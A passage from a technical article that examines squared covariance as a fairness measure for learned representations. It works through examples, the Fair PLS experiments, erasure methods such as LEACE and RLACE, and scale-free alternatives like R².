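This is the earlier formula for group averages with Ŷ in place of Z₁. The averages are now the two approval rates, so dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of S, gives the difference between them. For the six applicants, the covariance is −1/18 and the variance is 2/9, so the difference is −0.25, which matches in size the gap of 0.25 found earlier.

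Squaring makes substantial gaps between groups look negligible. If the groups are equally large, Var(S) is 0.25. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the squared covariance is 0.0025. The squared covariance reaches its maximum of 0.0625 when the lender approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

| Gap in approval rates | Covariance (p = 0.5) | Squared covariance |
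|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0125 | 0.00016 |
| 10 points | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| 20 points | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 50 points | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 100 points | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Readers should therefore take the square root of the squared covariance between decisions and a protected attribute, and divide by p(1 − p), before calling a value like 0.002 small.

Luo and colleagues extend the result to attributes with more than two categories. Code numbers such as 1 for one ethnic group and 3 for another have no numerical meaning, so they compare two groups at a time. For groups i and j, they keep only the members of those two groups, code them 0 and 1, and multiply the absolute covariance with the decisions by

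2 + P(S = i)/P(S = j) + P(S = j)/P(S = i).

This factor is one over the variance of the 0-or-1 code within the pair, so it equals 4 when the two groups are the same size. The overall gap is the largest value over all pairs.

The theorem concerns Cov(Ŷ, S), but De-Diego and colleagues report two other numbers for a representation. Guaranteeing parity for every later model would require limiting the covariance of S with every yes-or-no function of Z. The covariances of the features with S determine only the covariance of S with weighted sums of those features, before any cut-off is applied. Luo and colleagues instead train a probe to approximate the worst yes-or-no function.

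### What a small value limits

A squared covariance computed from real data is rarely exactly zero, but a small value still limits how far apart a linear predictor's average scores can be. The difference between the groups' average scores is

E[f(Z) | S = 1] − E[f(Z) | S = 0] = wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' lists of feature averages. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Since the distance between the group averages is ‖Cov(Z, S)‖ / (p(1 − p)),

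|E[f(Z) | S = 1] − E[f(Z) | S = 0]| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Cov(Z, S)‖ / (p(1 − p)).

The two sides are equal when the weight vector is parallel to the difference between the group averages. The lender's score gives both features a weight of 1, so ‖w‖ is √2 and the limit is √2 × 3, or about 4.24. Applicants with S = 1 have an average score of 3 and the others average 6, so the actual difference is 3.

The limit on the difference between the groups' average scores is useful only if the length of the weights is also limited. If the groups are equally large and the squared covariance is 0.0025, the averages can differ by at most 0.2 with weights of length 1, but by up to 10 with weights of length 50. A later model can therefore enlarge a small difference in averages by using larger weights. If the covariance is exactly zero, no choice of weights can produce a difference.

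No such limit exists for nonlinear predictors. The derivation uses the fact that the average of a linear function of Z depends only on the average of Z. The average of a squared feature also depends on the feature's spread. If a feature has an average of 0 in both groups but standard deviations of 1 and 2, its square averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, the squares average 1 and 100, and the covariance between the original feature and S is still zero. A neural network can compute such functions, so it may recover S after a linear edit has removed the covariance.

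Luo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that limiting Cov(S, Z) would extend their guarantees to regression and to classification with more than two classes. The inequality above supports this for the average predictions of a linear regression with bounded weights, but not for nonlinear models or for a choice among several classes.

### Later classifiers with two classes and with many

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether a later classifier's predictions can reveal S when a linear probe cannot find S in the representation. The term "log-linear" covers logistic regression and its multiclass extension, softmax regression, which computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. A representation has log-linear guardedness when such models can predict S at best only slightly better with it than without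 it.

With two classes, if no linear rule with a cut-off can predict S from Z, then nobody can predict S from a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ that comes from a linear score with a cut-off. Apart from a constant guess, Ŷ offers only two ways to guess S: guess that S equals Ŷ, or guess the opposite. Either guess is also a linear rule with a cut-off. The proof therefore needs an extra assumption, guardedness against models whose output depends only on which side of a boundary a person falls.

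Zero covariance does not meet that assumption. In the bell-curve example with equally large groups, guessing that everyone who scores above 1 belongs to the group with the wider spread, and everyone else to the other group, is right 57.5% of the time. Logistic regression would miss this rule because its log loss is lowest when it predicts the same probability for everyone.

A second result, from Ravfogel and colleagues, uses this accuracy to bound the parity gap. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear rule guesses S correctly more than 50% + ε of the time. The later classifier's "independence gap" is then at most 4ε. The independence gap adds the difference in positive rates to the equal difference in negative rates, so the ordinary parity gap is at most 2ε. In the bell-curve example, the guess is 7.5 points better than chance and the parity gap is twice that, 15 points. The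 result holds even if the groups have very different shares of each outcome. An auditor who wants assurance about linear yes-or-no decisions therefore needs to know the best accuracy a linear rule with a cut-off can reach, which the squared covariance does not provide.

The protection fails when the later classifier chooses among more than two classes. In a version of their example, people form four equal clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have S = 1, and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have S = 0. Both groups average (0, 0), so the covariance is zero. A four-class softmax classifier can give each class a weight vector pointing into a different quadrant. Its prediction then matches the person's quadrant, so S can be inferred with certainty. Each of the four scores is linear and has the same average in both groups, but picking the highest score is nonlinear.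 If a lender used such a classifier to assign applicants to four loan products, the product alone would reveal an applicant's group.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear output layer can recover an attribute after linear erasure if the classifier has enough classes and straight boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one group. Researchers had previously assumed that a linear output layer could not do this.

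Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT vectors for the same kind of biographies, after using RLACE to remove gender. RLACE searches for a projection that prevents a linear probe from predicting gender. Afterwards, their log-linear models guessed gender at most 2% more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. For two classes, they drew 15 random pairs of professions. Ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less about gender than the original vectors contained. Classifiers trained to leak gender through a yes-or-no label did recover some of it on held-out data, which they attribute to RLACE generalising imperfectly.

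With more classes, a classifier trained to leak needed only four to eight labels to recover gender almost perfectly. Those labels did not correspond to professions, because the training rewarded only recovering gender. The experiment shows that a leaking classifier exists, though an ordinary one may leak far less. But if a lender passes its representation to outside companies, a guarantee meant to cover every later model fails if even one such classifier exists.

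## What does the covariance with predictions add?

An encoder could reduce the squared covariance between Z and S to zero by giving every applicant the same vector. Nobody could then infer an applicant's sex from the representation or use it to predict repayment. A low covariance with the attribute is therefore desirable only if the representation is still useful. De-Diego and colleagues also report the squared covariance between Z and the predictions Ŷ of a model trained on Z, which can serve as a check on usefulness.

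### What the number can and cannot show

For a linear score Ŷ = b + wᵀZ, a value of zero has a definite meaning. The variance of such a score is

Var(Ŷ) = wᵀCov(Z, Ŷ),

so if every feature has zero covariance with the score, the score has no variance and everyone receives the same one. A positive value means that the scores vary with Z.

Covariance with yes-or-no decisions is harder to interpret. If a model's scores range from 0.05 to 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.5, the model refuses everyone. The decisions then have zero covariance with Z, although the scores still rank the applicants. A nonlinear rule can also produce zero covariance. Suppose a feature is distributed symmetrically around its average, and a model approves people at both extremes and refuses those in the middle. Its decisions have zero covariance with the feature even though they depend only on that feature.

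A high value also does not mean that the predictions are right, because the calculation does not use the true outcome Y. In the Fair PLS experiments on US law students, the squared covariance between the predictions and the representation was 0.022 for a decision tree and 0.010 for logistic regression, even though the tree was less accurate (85% versus 90%).

The number is also a single total over all features, so predictions that rely on the features associated with S can produce the same total as predictions that rely on the other features.

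### How the three covariances are linked

Whether a linear score depends on S can be worked out from the full lists of covariances. Let Σ again be the covariance matrix of Z. For Ŷ = b + wᵀZ,

Cov(Z, Ŷ) = Σw

Cov(Ŷ, S) = wᵀCov(Z, S).

If no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, Σ has an inverse and the upper equation gives w = Σ⁻¹Cov(Z, Ŷ). Substituting this into the lower one gives

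Cov(Ŷ, S) = Cov(Ŷ, Z) Σ⁻¹ Cov(Z, S),

where Cov(Ŷ, Z) is the list Cov(Z, Ŷ) written as a row.

The lender's score for the six applicants is Z₁ + Z₂. Its covariances with the two features are 10/3 and 5/3, and multiplying them by Σ⁻¹ recovers the weights, 1 and 1. The features' covariances with S are −2/3 and 0, so Cov(Ŷ, S) is their sum, −2/3. The group averages of the score, 3 and 6, give the same result, since 2/9 × (3 − 6) = −2/3.

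The formula is simplest when the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Then Σ⁻¹ drops out, and the covariance of the score with S is the sum of the products Cov(Ŷ, Z_j) × Cov(Z_j, S). If θ is the angle between the two lists of covariances, this means

Cov(Ŷ, S)² = ‖Cov(Z, Ŷ)‖² × ‖Cov(Z, S)‖² × cos²θ.

The two numbers in the Fair PLS pair are the squared lengths of the lists, and the pair contains nothing about the angle. With a single feature, cos²θ is 1, so the pair fixes the size of the score's covariance with S. With two or more features, cos²θ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the pair provides only an upper limit. (Fair PLS components are uncorrelated but have different variances, so each product must also be divided by the variance of its component.)

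The formula is only approximate for decisions, because applying a cut-off adds a nonlinear part to Ŷ, which can have its own covariance with S. For the lender's decisions, the formula gives −0.083, while the true covariance is −0.056.

### Two predictors with the same pair of numbers

Suppose two binary attributes, Z₁ and Z₂, divide a population into four equally common types of people. Z₁ identifies the protected group, and Z₂ is independent of it. Predictor A approves people with Z₁ = 1, and predictor B approves people with Z₂ = 1.

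| Z₁ | Z₂ | S | Decision of A | Decision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predictors A and B use the same representation, which has two features. The first feature has a covariance of 0.5 with S, and the second has a covariance of 0 with S. A's decisions have a covariance of 0.5 with the first feature and 0 with the second, while B's decisions have a covariance of 0 with the first and 0.5 with the second.

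| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared covariance of Z with S | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared covariance of Z with Ŷ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of Ŷ with S | 0.25 | 0 |
| Approval rate, S = 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Approval rate, S = 0 | 0% | 50% |

Predictor A, which approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, has the same pair of squared covariances as predictor B, which treats the groups identically. Many scores between these two also have that pair. For example, 0.3Z₁ + 0.4Z₂ has a squared covariance of 0.25 with Z and a covariance of 0.15 with S.

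An auditor must therefore also report Cov(Ŷ, S) to show whether predictions depend on the protected attribute. For yes-or-no decisions, dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the difference in approval rates. De-Diego and colleagues report the disparate impact ratio for each classifier, which serves the same purpose. Their readers need that ratio to distinguish a predictor like A from one like B.

### The Fair PLS experiments

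De-Diego and colleagues tested Fair PLS on six public datasets: Adult Income (48,842 US census records), German Credit (1,000 bank customers), Law School (21,791 students), Diabetes (101,766 hospital records), COMPAS (7,214 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida), and Communities and Crimes (1,994 US communities). The protected attribute is sex in Adult Income, age in German Credit, and race in the other four.

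One experiment measured the representation alone and averaged over three random splits into training and test data. The other averaged over seven splits and trained three kinds of model on the representation, all with default settings: logistic regression, a decision tree, and boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. The task was classification except in Communities and Crimes, where the models predicted a crime rate. The table below gives the classification results for η of 0 (ordinary PLS), 1 and 2. The covariance with predictions, the accuracy and the first of the two disparate impact ratios are for logistic regression.

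| Dataset | η | Squared cov. with S | Squared cov. with Ŷ | Accuracy | Ratio | Ratio, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0 | 0.068 | 0.224 | 84.0% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| | 1 | 0.062 | 0.190 | 83.3% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| | 2 | 0.0046 | 0 | 76.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| German Credit | 0 | 0.080 | 0.161 | 71.6% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | 1 | 0.045 | 0.107 | 70.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| | 2 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 70.5% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
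| Law School | 0 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 90.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 90.0% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 90.0% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.0047 | 0.115 | 62.4% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.071 | 61.8% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | 2 | 0.0013 | 0 | 60.1% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.034 | 0.329 | 89.2% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | 1 | 0.029 | 0.323 | 89.1% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | 0.030 | 0.323 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

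On Adult Income, raising η from 0 to 2 cut the squared covariance with sex by 93%, and the disparate impact ratio of logistic regression rose from 0.24 to 1.00, which is perfect parity. But the covariance with the predictions also fell to zero, which suggests that the model was making the same prediction for everyone. Its accuracy was 76.07%, with almost no variation between splits. A model that always predicts a low income would have the same accuracy, because 76.07% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. If nobody receives a positive prediction, the disparate impact ratio is zero divided by zero, and the software would have reported 1.00 only by convention.

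At η = 2, the ratio and the covariance with S both look excellent, but the covariance with predictions is zero, which is the clearest sign that something has gone wrong. Logistic regression showed the same pattern on Diabetes and nearly the same one on Law School, with a ratio of 1.00 on both.

A representation may still be useful even if everyone receives the same decision. In the experiment on representations, the Adult components at η = 2 kept 81% of their squared covariance with income, and the Diabetes components kept 92% of theirs with readmission to hospital. The components may still rank people correctly without moving anyone across the cut-off. An AUROC would show whether they do, because it needs no cut-off, but De-Diego and colleagues report only accuracy.

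Boosted trees trained on the same Adult representation did not give everyone the same answer. One group's rate of positive predictions was 0.61 times the other's, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across splits, even though the squared covariance with sex was only 0.0046. The decision tree's ratio was 0.85. A small covariance with predictions does not guarantee equal treatment either, since it was only 0.0018 for the boosted trees. These results contradict De-Diego and colleagues' claim that any model trained on the representation will be fair.

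They also pick η = 1 as the best trade-off between accuracy and parity for every model on Adult Income and Diabetes. This is plausible for logistic regression on Diabetes, where the ratio rose from 0.66 to 0.78 and accuracy fell by less than one point. But on Adult Income, the same model became slightly less accurate and its ratio fell from 0.24 to 0.23. Both ratios are below the 0.36 that De-Diego and colleagues measured in the recorded incomes, so the model's predictions differed more between women and men than the recorded incomes did.

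On COMPAS, the squared covariance with race barely changed, and neither did the ratio for logistic regression or boosted trees. The decision tree's ratio rose from 0.79 to 0.92, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 64%. De-Diego and colleagues also found that race was among the most important inputs to the components at η = 0 but not at η = 1, and they infer that it does not affect the Fair PLS components. However, the components' squared covariance with race only fell from 0.034 to 0.029, which is possible because other inputs can carry the association even when race is not among the most important.

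Comparing squared covariances across datasets is riskier than comparing them across values of η within one dataset, because the raw numbers do not share a scale between datasets. At η = 0, German Credit had a squared covariance of 0.080 with age and a ratio of 0.85, while Diabetes had a squared covariance of 0.0047 with race and a ratio of 0.66. If the scale were shared, a reader would expect German Credit to have the lower ratio.

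For the crime rates, De-Diego and colleagues report a KS value, presumably the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions, and it is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. At η = 1, the distance for linear regression fell from 0.82 to 0.70, and its mean squared error fell from 0.034 to 0.028. The distance for boosted trees also fell, from 0.76 to 0.67, but their error rose from 0.025 to 0.032. Raising η to 2 changed little, and predictions for the two groups of communities remained very different.

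### Inconsistencies in the published results

The method looks better in the experiment on representations than in the experiment on predictions. For each experiment, the table shows how much the squared covariances with S and with Y fell between η = 0 and η = 2.

| Dataset | Fall in cov. with S, representation experiment | Fall in cov. with S, prediction experiment | Fall in cov. with Y, representation experiment |
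|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 84% | 93% | 19% |
| German Credit | 83% | 52% | 15% |
| Law School | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| Diabetes | 92% | 72% | 8% |
| COMPAS | 57% | 13% | 10% |
| Communities and Crimes | 74% | 32% | 33% |

Adult Income looks like an exception only at η = 2. At η = 1, the covariance with sex fell by 65% in the experiment on representations (0.135 to 0.047) and by 8% in the experiment on predictions (0.068 to 0.062). A constant difference in how the researchers combined the components would not explain this gap, because it would leave the percentages alike. The amount of covariance with the target that is lost when S is removed also varies widely. Law School lost 90% of its covariance with grades, probably because it has only three input columns, so little other information remains once S is removed.

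The comparison with Fair PCA is harder to reconcile. Fair PCA, by Kleindessner and colleagues, is a version of principal component analysis that equalises the group averages of each component. De-Diego and colleagues built two components with Fair PCA and two with Fair PLS on Adult Income, and state that both methods reach full parity, a disparate impact ratio of 1. They report that Fair PCA has an accuracy of 76.5% with logistic regression and 74.8% with a decision tree, while Fair PLS has more than 83% and 78%.

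In the main results on the same dataset, logistic regression exceeds 83% accuracy only at η = 0 and η = 1, where its ratio is 0.24 or 0.23. At a ratio of 1.00, its accuracy is 76.1%, slightly below Fair PCA's. The decision tree does not exceed 78% at any of the three values of η. The main experiment used three to five components instead of two, but using fewer components would not normally make a model seven points more accurate at parity. The claim that Fair PLS predicts much better than Fair PCA at equal fairness is best set aside until someone reproduces the comparison.

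### Does less encoding mean fairer decisions?

Fair PLS is only one method, tested on six datasets. Other researchers have studied more generally whether models whose representations reveal less about S also make fairer decisions. They mostly measure leakage with probes instead of covariances, and most compare error rates between groups instead of approval rates.

The strongest evidence for a connection comes from medical imaging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models to detect disease on chest X-rays, varying the task, the protected attribute, the training algorithm and its settings. They froze each model's representation and trained a probe to predict the patient's age, race or sex from it. Among models for the same task, those whose probes predicted the attribute more accurately tended to have larger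 gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

These correlations do not show that the encoding caused the gaps, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Age is also a difficult test case because it is related to disease. A representation that captures signs of illness well will contain some information about age, whether or not the model takes shortcuts.

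Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, found almost no relationship between leakage and fairness in text classification. They compared ordinary training with seven bias-reduction methods on two tasks. The first was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with the author's dialect (African American or Standard American English) as the protected attribute. The second was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, with gender as the protected attribute. Leakage is the success rate of a neural-network probe, and the fairness score is 100 minus the typical gap between the groups' true-positive rates, in points.

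| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| FairBatch (adjusts how often each group is sampled) | 88.4 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| Gate (gives the model the attribute) | 100.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Contrastive training (mixes the groups together) | 54.2 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 |

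Gate feeds the protected attribute to the model, so the probe always recovers it, yet Gate's decisions were among the fairest on both tasks. Contrastive training brought leakage on the tweets close to 50%, the level of random guessing, but was slightly less fair than three methods that leaked far more. On the biographies, contrastive training had the lowest leakage and also the lowest fairness score.

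Across methods, the correlation between low leakage and fair decisions was 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies. Neither figure is precise. Shen and colleagues put the methods into five groups, fitted a bell curve to the results of each and drew 20,000 random points from it, so the large sample contains only the information from a handful of methods. The individual cases are more persuasive than the correlations, and Gate alone is enough to refute the idea that fair decisions require a representation free of the attribute.

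The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues mostly varied the settings within a few training algorithms, while Shen and colleagues included methods that change the decisions without trying to change the representation. Leakage may track unfairness among similar models but predict it poorly across different kinds of model.

### Why a model can encode an attribute without using it

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives an explanation that matches the formula for linear scores. The last layer of an image classifier is a weighted sum of features. A probe for race keeps the features but learns new weights, so its success gives no information about the weights the disease classifier uses. In the paper's toy example, one pair of features lets a model separate both colours and shapes perfectly,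 although shape is irrelevant to colour. The paper concludes that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute.

In a test on 127,118 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, a probe on a disease classifier's representation recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A probe on a network trained only on everyday photographs also scored 0.78, although that network could not have learned to associate race with disease. A probe on a network with random weights scored 0.67. Much of what a probe finds was therefore already in the images, and the disease classifier did not need to learn it.

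The disparities in error rates had more than one source. With the same cut-off for everyone, the classifier wrongly declared Black patients healthy at a rate 3 percentage points above the 20% target. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and rates of disease, that disparity disappeared, but the classifier was still worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. A measure of encoding would have been the same for both tasks, because they share one representation.

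Whether the representation encodes the attribute still matters because, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out, a model can learn a separate rule for each group only if it can tell the groups apart. If it can't, it must apply the same mixture of rules to everyone. How easily a model can tell groups apart varies greatly, with classifiers trained to recognise the group having AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.99 across eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute.

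### What happens when researchers remove the attribute

Correlations across models don't show what would happen if someone removed the attribute from a given representation. Parikh and colleagues removed it in the Taiwanese credit experiment from the first section, and the violation of equalized odds grew. When they ran the same test on six other prediction tasks, the parity gap fell to 0.05 or less in every task, but the effect on equalized odds was mixed.

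| Task | Best probe's AUROC | Parity gap | Violation of equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities and Crimes | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 |

| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| X-rays: edema | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart | 0.98 → 0.64 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

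On the Dutch census data, equalizing the rates of positive decisions made the groups' error rates much less equal. It also made the model much worse at predicting the outcome, lowering its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. In COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, removing the attribute reduced the gaps in both positive decisions and error rates, with little loss of accuracy on the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the methods in earlier studies helped because they removed only part of the information and so acted as a mild constraint on training. Their own X-ray results fit this, since probes could still recover sex with an AUROC above 0.6.

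Askari and Golnari's *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) comes closer to testing squared covariance, because it removes information with LEACE, the edit that brings the covariance to zero. They erased sex, race and age together from the representations of two pretrained image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, then trained small neural networks on CheXpert to detect disease. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which the networks declared sick patients healthy, and compared each group with the largest group for that attribute.

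With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points for patients under 40, and from 8.6 to 3.5 for those aged 40 to 60. With RAD-DINO, the gap for the under-40s fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 and over, erasure on BiomedCLIP reversed the gap, from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients on BiomedCLIP fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but three training runs were too few to rule out no change. The networks' AUROC for disease dropped by 0.01 to 0.02.

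The results for sex show most clearly that strong encoding of an attribute does not imply unfair predictions. Before erasure, a linear probe recovered sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.998, higher than for age or race, yet the underdiagnosis gap between women and men was close to zero. After erasure, a nonlinear probe still reached 0.994, and the gap remained close to zero. Ranking the three attributes by how strongly RAD-DINO encodes them would therefore have put sex first, even though it had the smallest gap.

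Askari and Golnari attribute the improvement for younger patients to removing age information. That is the most likely explanation, but they erased all three attributes in one step, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of erasing age.

### Other tasks and other hospitals

A covariance with predictions describes one model on one task, so a good result for repayment does not carry over to the lender's other models. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested this by training fair representations with one outcome and using them to predict others. Results were much worse when the new outcome was only weakly related to the original. On a health dataset, some supposedly fair representations led to larger parity gaps than a representation built without a fairness constraint. A lender should therefore compute Cov(Ŷ, S) again for every model it builds.

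The same problem arises when a model is used on a new population, where weaker encoding of the attribute may be an advantage. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang et al., 2023 preprint) tested X-ray models trained at a Boston hospital on data from other hospitals. Models with small fairness gaps in Boston often had large ones elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites.

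They then compared ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Their P-value, about 10⁻⁹³, is far smaller than a rank test on 42 cases per method could produce. The test presumably counted the 1,000 resamples of those cases as separate cases, which would greatly overstate the certainty. The direction of the result is still informative because the comparison covers several hospitals in different countries.

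Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a theoretical reason to expect the two settings to differ. They prove fundamental limits on what fair representation learning can achieve when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. It could then improve performance only if the population changes, for example if race and diagnosis are correlated at one hospital but not at the next. For a lender whose future applicants will resemble its past ones, removing sex from the representation mainly brings men's and women's approval rates closer together, which the lender can check by comparing those rates directly.

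## When do scale, group size or sampling noise distort the number?

In the Fair PLS experiments, German Credit had a far higher squared covariance than Diabetes, although its approval rates were closer to parity. Such reversals can happen even when the dependence between Z and S is purely linear, because squared covariance also depends on feature units, group sizes, the number of features and the sample size.

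### Scale

Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies each covariance by 10 and the squared covariance by 100. A linear probe with no penalty on large weights can divide its weights by 10 and make the same predictions, so the leakage has not changed.

For the same reason, the squared covariance can be tiny even when the representation reveals S completely. Suppose a representation has one feature, Z = 0.01·S, so that Z determines S exactly. If the groups are equally large, the covariance of Z with S is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and the squared covariance is about 0.000006.

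A neural network can exploit this during training. If it shrinks its representation and enlarges the next layer's weights to compensate, a penalty on squared covariance falls while S stays just as easy to recover. Fair PLS prevents the crudest version by standardising its inputs and fixing the length of its weights. Its components can still differ in variance, however. For a component t,

Cov(t, S)² = Corr(t, S)² × Var(t) × Var(S),

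so a component with a tenth of the variance has a tenth of the squared covariance at the same correlation.

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how far variance and association can diverge. It compares a representation built from a patient's raw medical data with one built from the features an expert would use. One matched pair of features has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.3. The squared correlations differ by a factor of about 5, but the squared covariances, 0.49 and 0.000009, differ by a factor of about 54,000.

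### A scale-free version

The share of the variance of S that a linear regression on Z explains does not depend on units. As in the LEACE formula, let c be the list of covariances Cov(Z, S) and Σ the covariance matrix of Z. The regression's weights are then Σ⁻¹c, so its predictions have a variance of cᵀΣ⁻¹c. Dividing that by the variance of S gives

R² = Cov(S, Z) Var(Z)⁻¹ Cov(Z, S) / Var(S).

R² lies between 0 and 1. For Z = 0.01·S, it is 0.00000625 / (0.000025 × 0.25) = 1, which correctly indicates complete leakage. R² is zero exactly when every covariance is zero, so R² = 0 has the same implications as zero covariance.

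Researchers also use milder corrections, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for comparing neural networks with one another or with brain recordings. For a single attribute, linear CKA divides the squared covariance by Var(S) and by the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Σ. CKA stays the same if we rotate the representation or multiply all of it by one number, but other linear changes can alter it (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*). Researchers can also divide each feature by its standard deviation, which turns the squared covariances into squared correlations times Var(S).

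The table shows these measures for the six applicants, first with the original features and then after three changes that a linear probe could undo.

| Measure | Original | Z₁ and Z₂ × 10 | Only Z₁ × 10 | Z₁ + Z₂ in place of Z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared covariance | 0.44 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.44 |
| CKA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Sum of squared correlations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| R² | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

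Standardising stops a feature in dollars from dominating one in years, but the sum of squared correlations still ignores correlations between features. If an encoder outputs 100 copies of a feature whose correlation with S is 0.1, the squared correlations add up to 1, yet a regression on all the copies explains only 1% of the variance of S. For the six applicants, the sum is too low instead. Z₂ is independent of S, but it helps a regression because it accounts for some of the variation in Z₁ that is unrelated to S. R² is therefore 0.90, while the squared correlations add up to only 0.75. Another drawback of standardising is that the total now changes when we rotate the representation.

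Scale sometimes affects leakage. If the lender rounds every feature to one decimal place before sharing it, Z = 0.01·S becomes 0 for everyone. A later model with a strict limit on its weights would also gain little from such a small feature. R² measures what a linear model could recover with no limit on precision or weights.

### Group size and number of features

The squared covariance equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared distance between the group averages, where p is the share of people with S = 1. If the averages differ by 1 on a single feature, the squared covariance is 0.0625 when the groups are equally large and about 0.0023 when one group makes up 5% of the population. If a lender's share of applicants with S = 1 fell from 50% to 20%, the value would drop by 59%, even if the encoder and both groups' averages stayed the same.

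Dividing by p²(1 − p)² removes this effect. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) achieve the same in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* by labeling each member of one group with 1 divided by that group's size, and each member of the other group with −1 divided by that group's size. Multiplying a feature by these labels and adding up over people then gives the difference between the group averages.

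R² depends less on group size than squared covariance does, but group size still affects it. If the group averages differ by one within-group standard deviation, R² is 0.20 for equal groups and 0.045 when one group makes up 5% of the data (p = 0.05). The difference between group averages, measured in within-group standard deviations, is therefore more useful than R² or squared covariance for comparing datasets.

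When an attribute has several categories, small groups have little influence on the total, so it can be low even when leakage about a small minority is severe. For example, a group with 2% of the population and an average 2 units away from everyone else's contributes (0.02 × 0.98 × 2)², or about 0.0015. A group with half the population contributes more, 0.0025, with a gap of only 0.2.

Squared covariance summed over features also grows with the number of features, so outputting every feature twice doubles it. Averaging over features would prevent that, but an encoder could then lower the average by adding features of pure noise. Neither duplicating features nor adding noise changes the population value of R².

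### How much covariance chance produces

In a finite sample, covariances are almost never exactly zero, even if Z and S are independent. Squaring makes every error positive, so the errors add up across features instead of cancelling.

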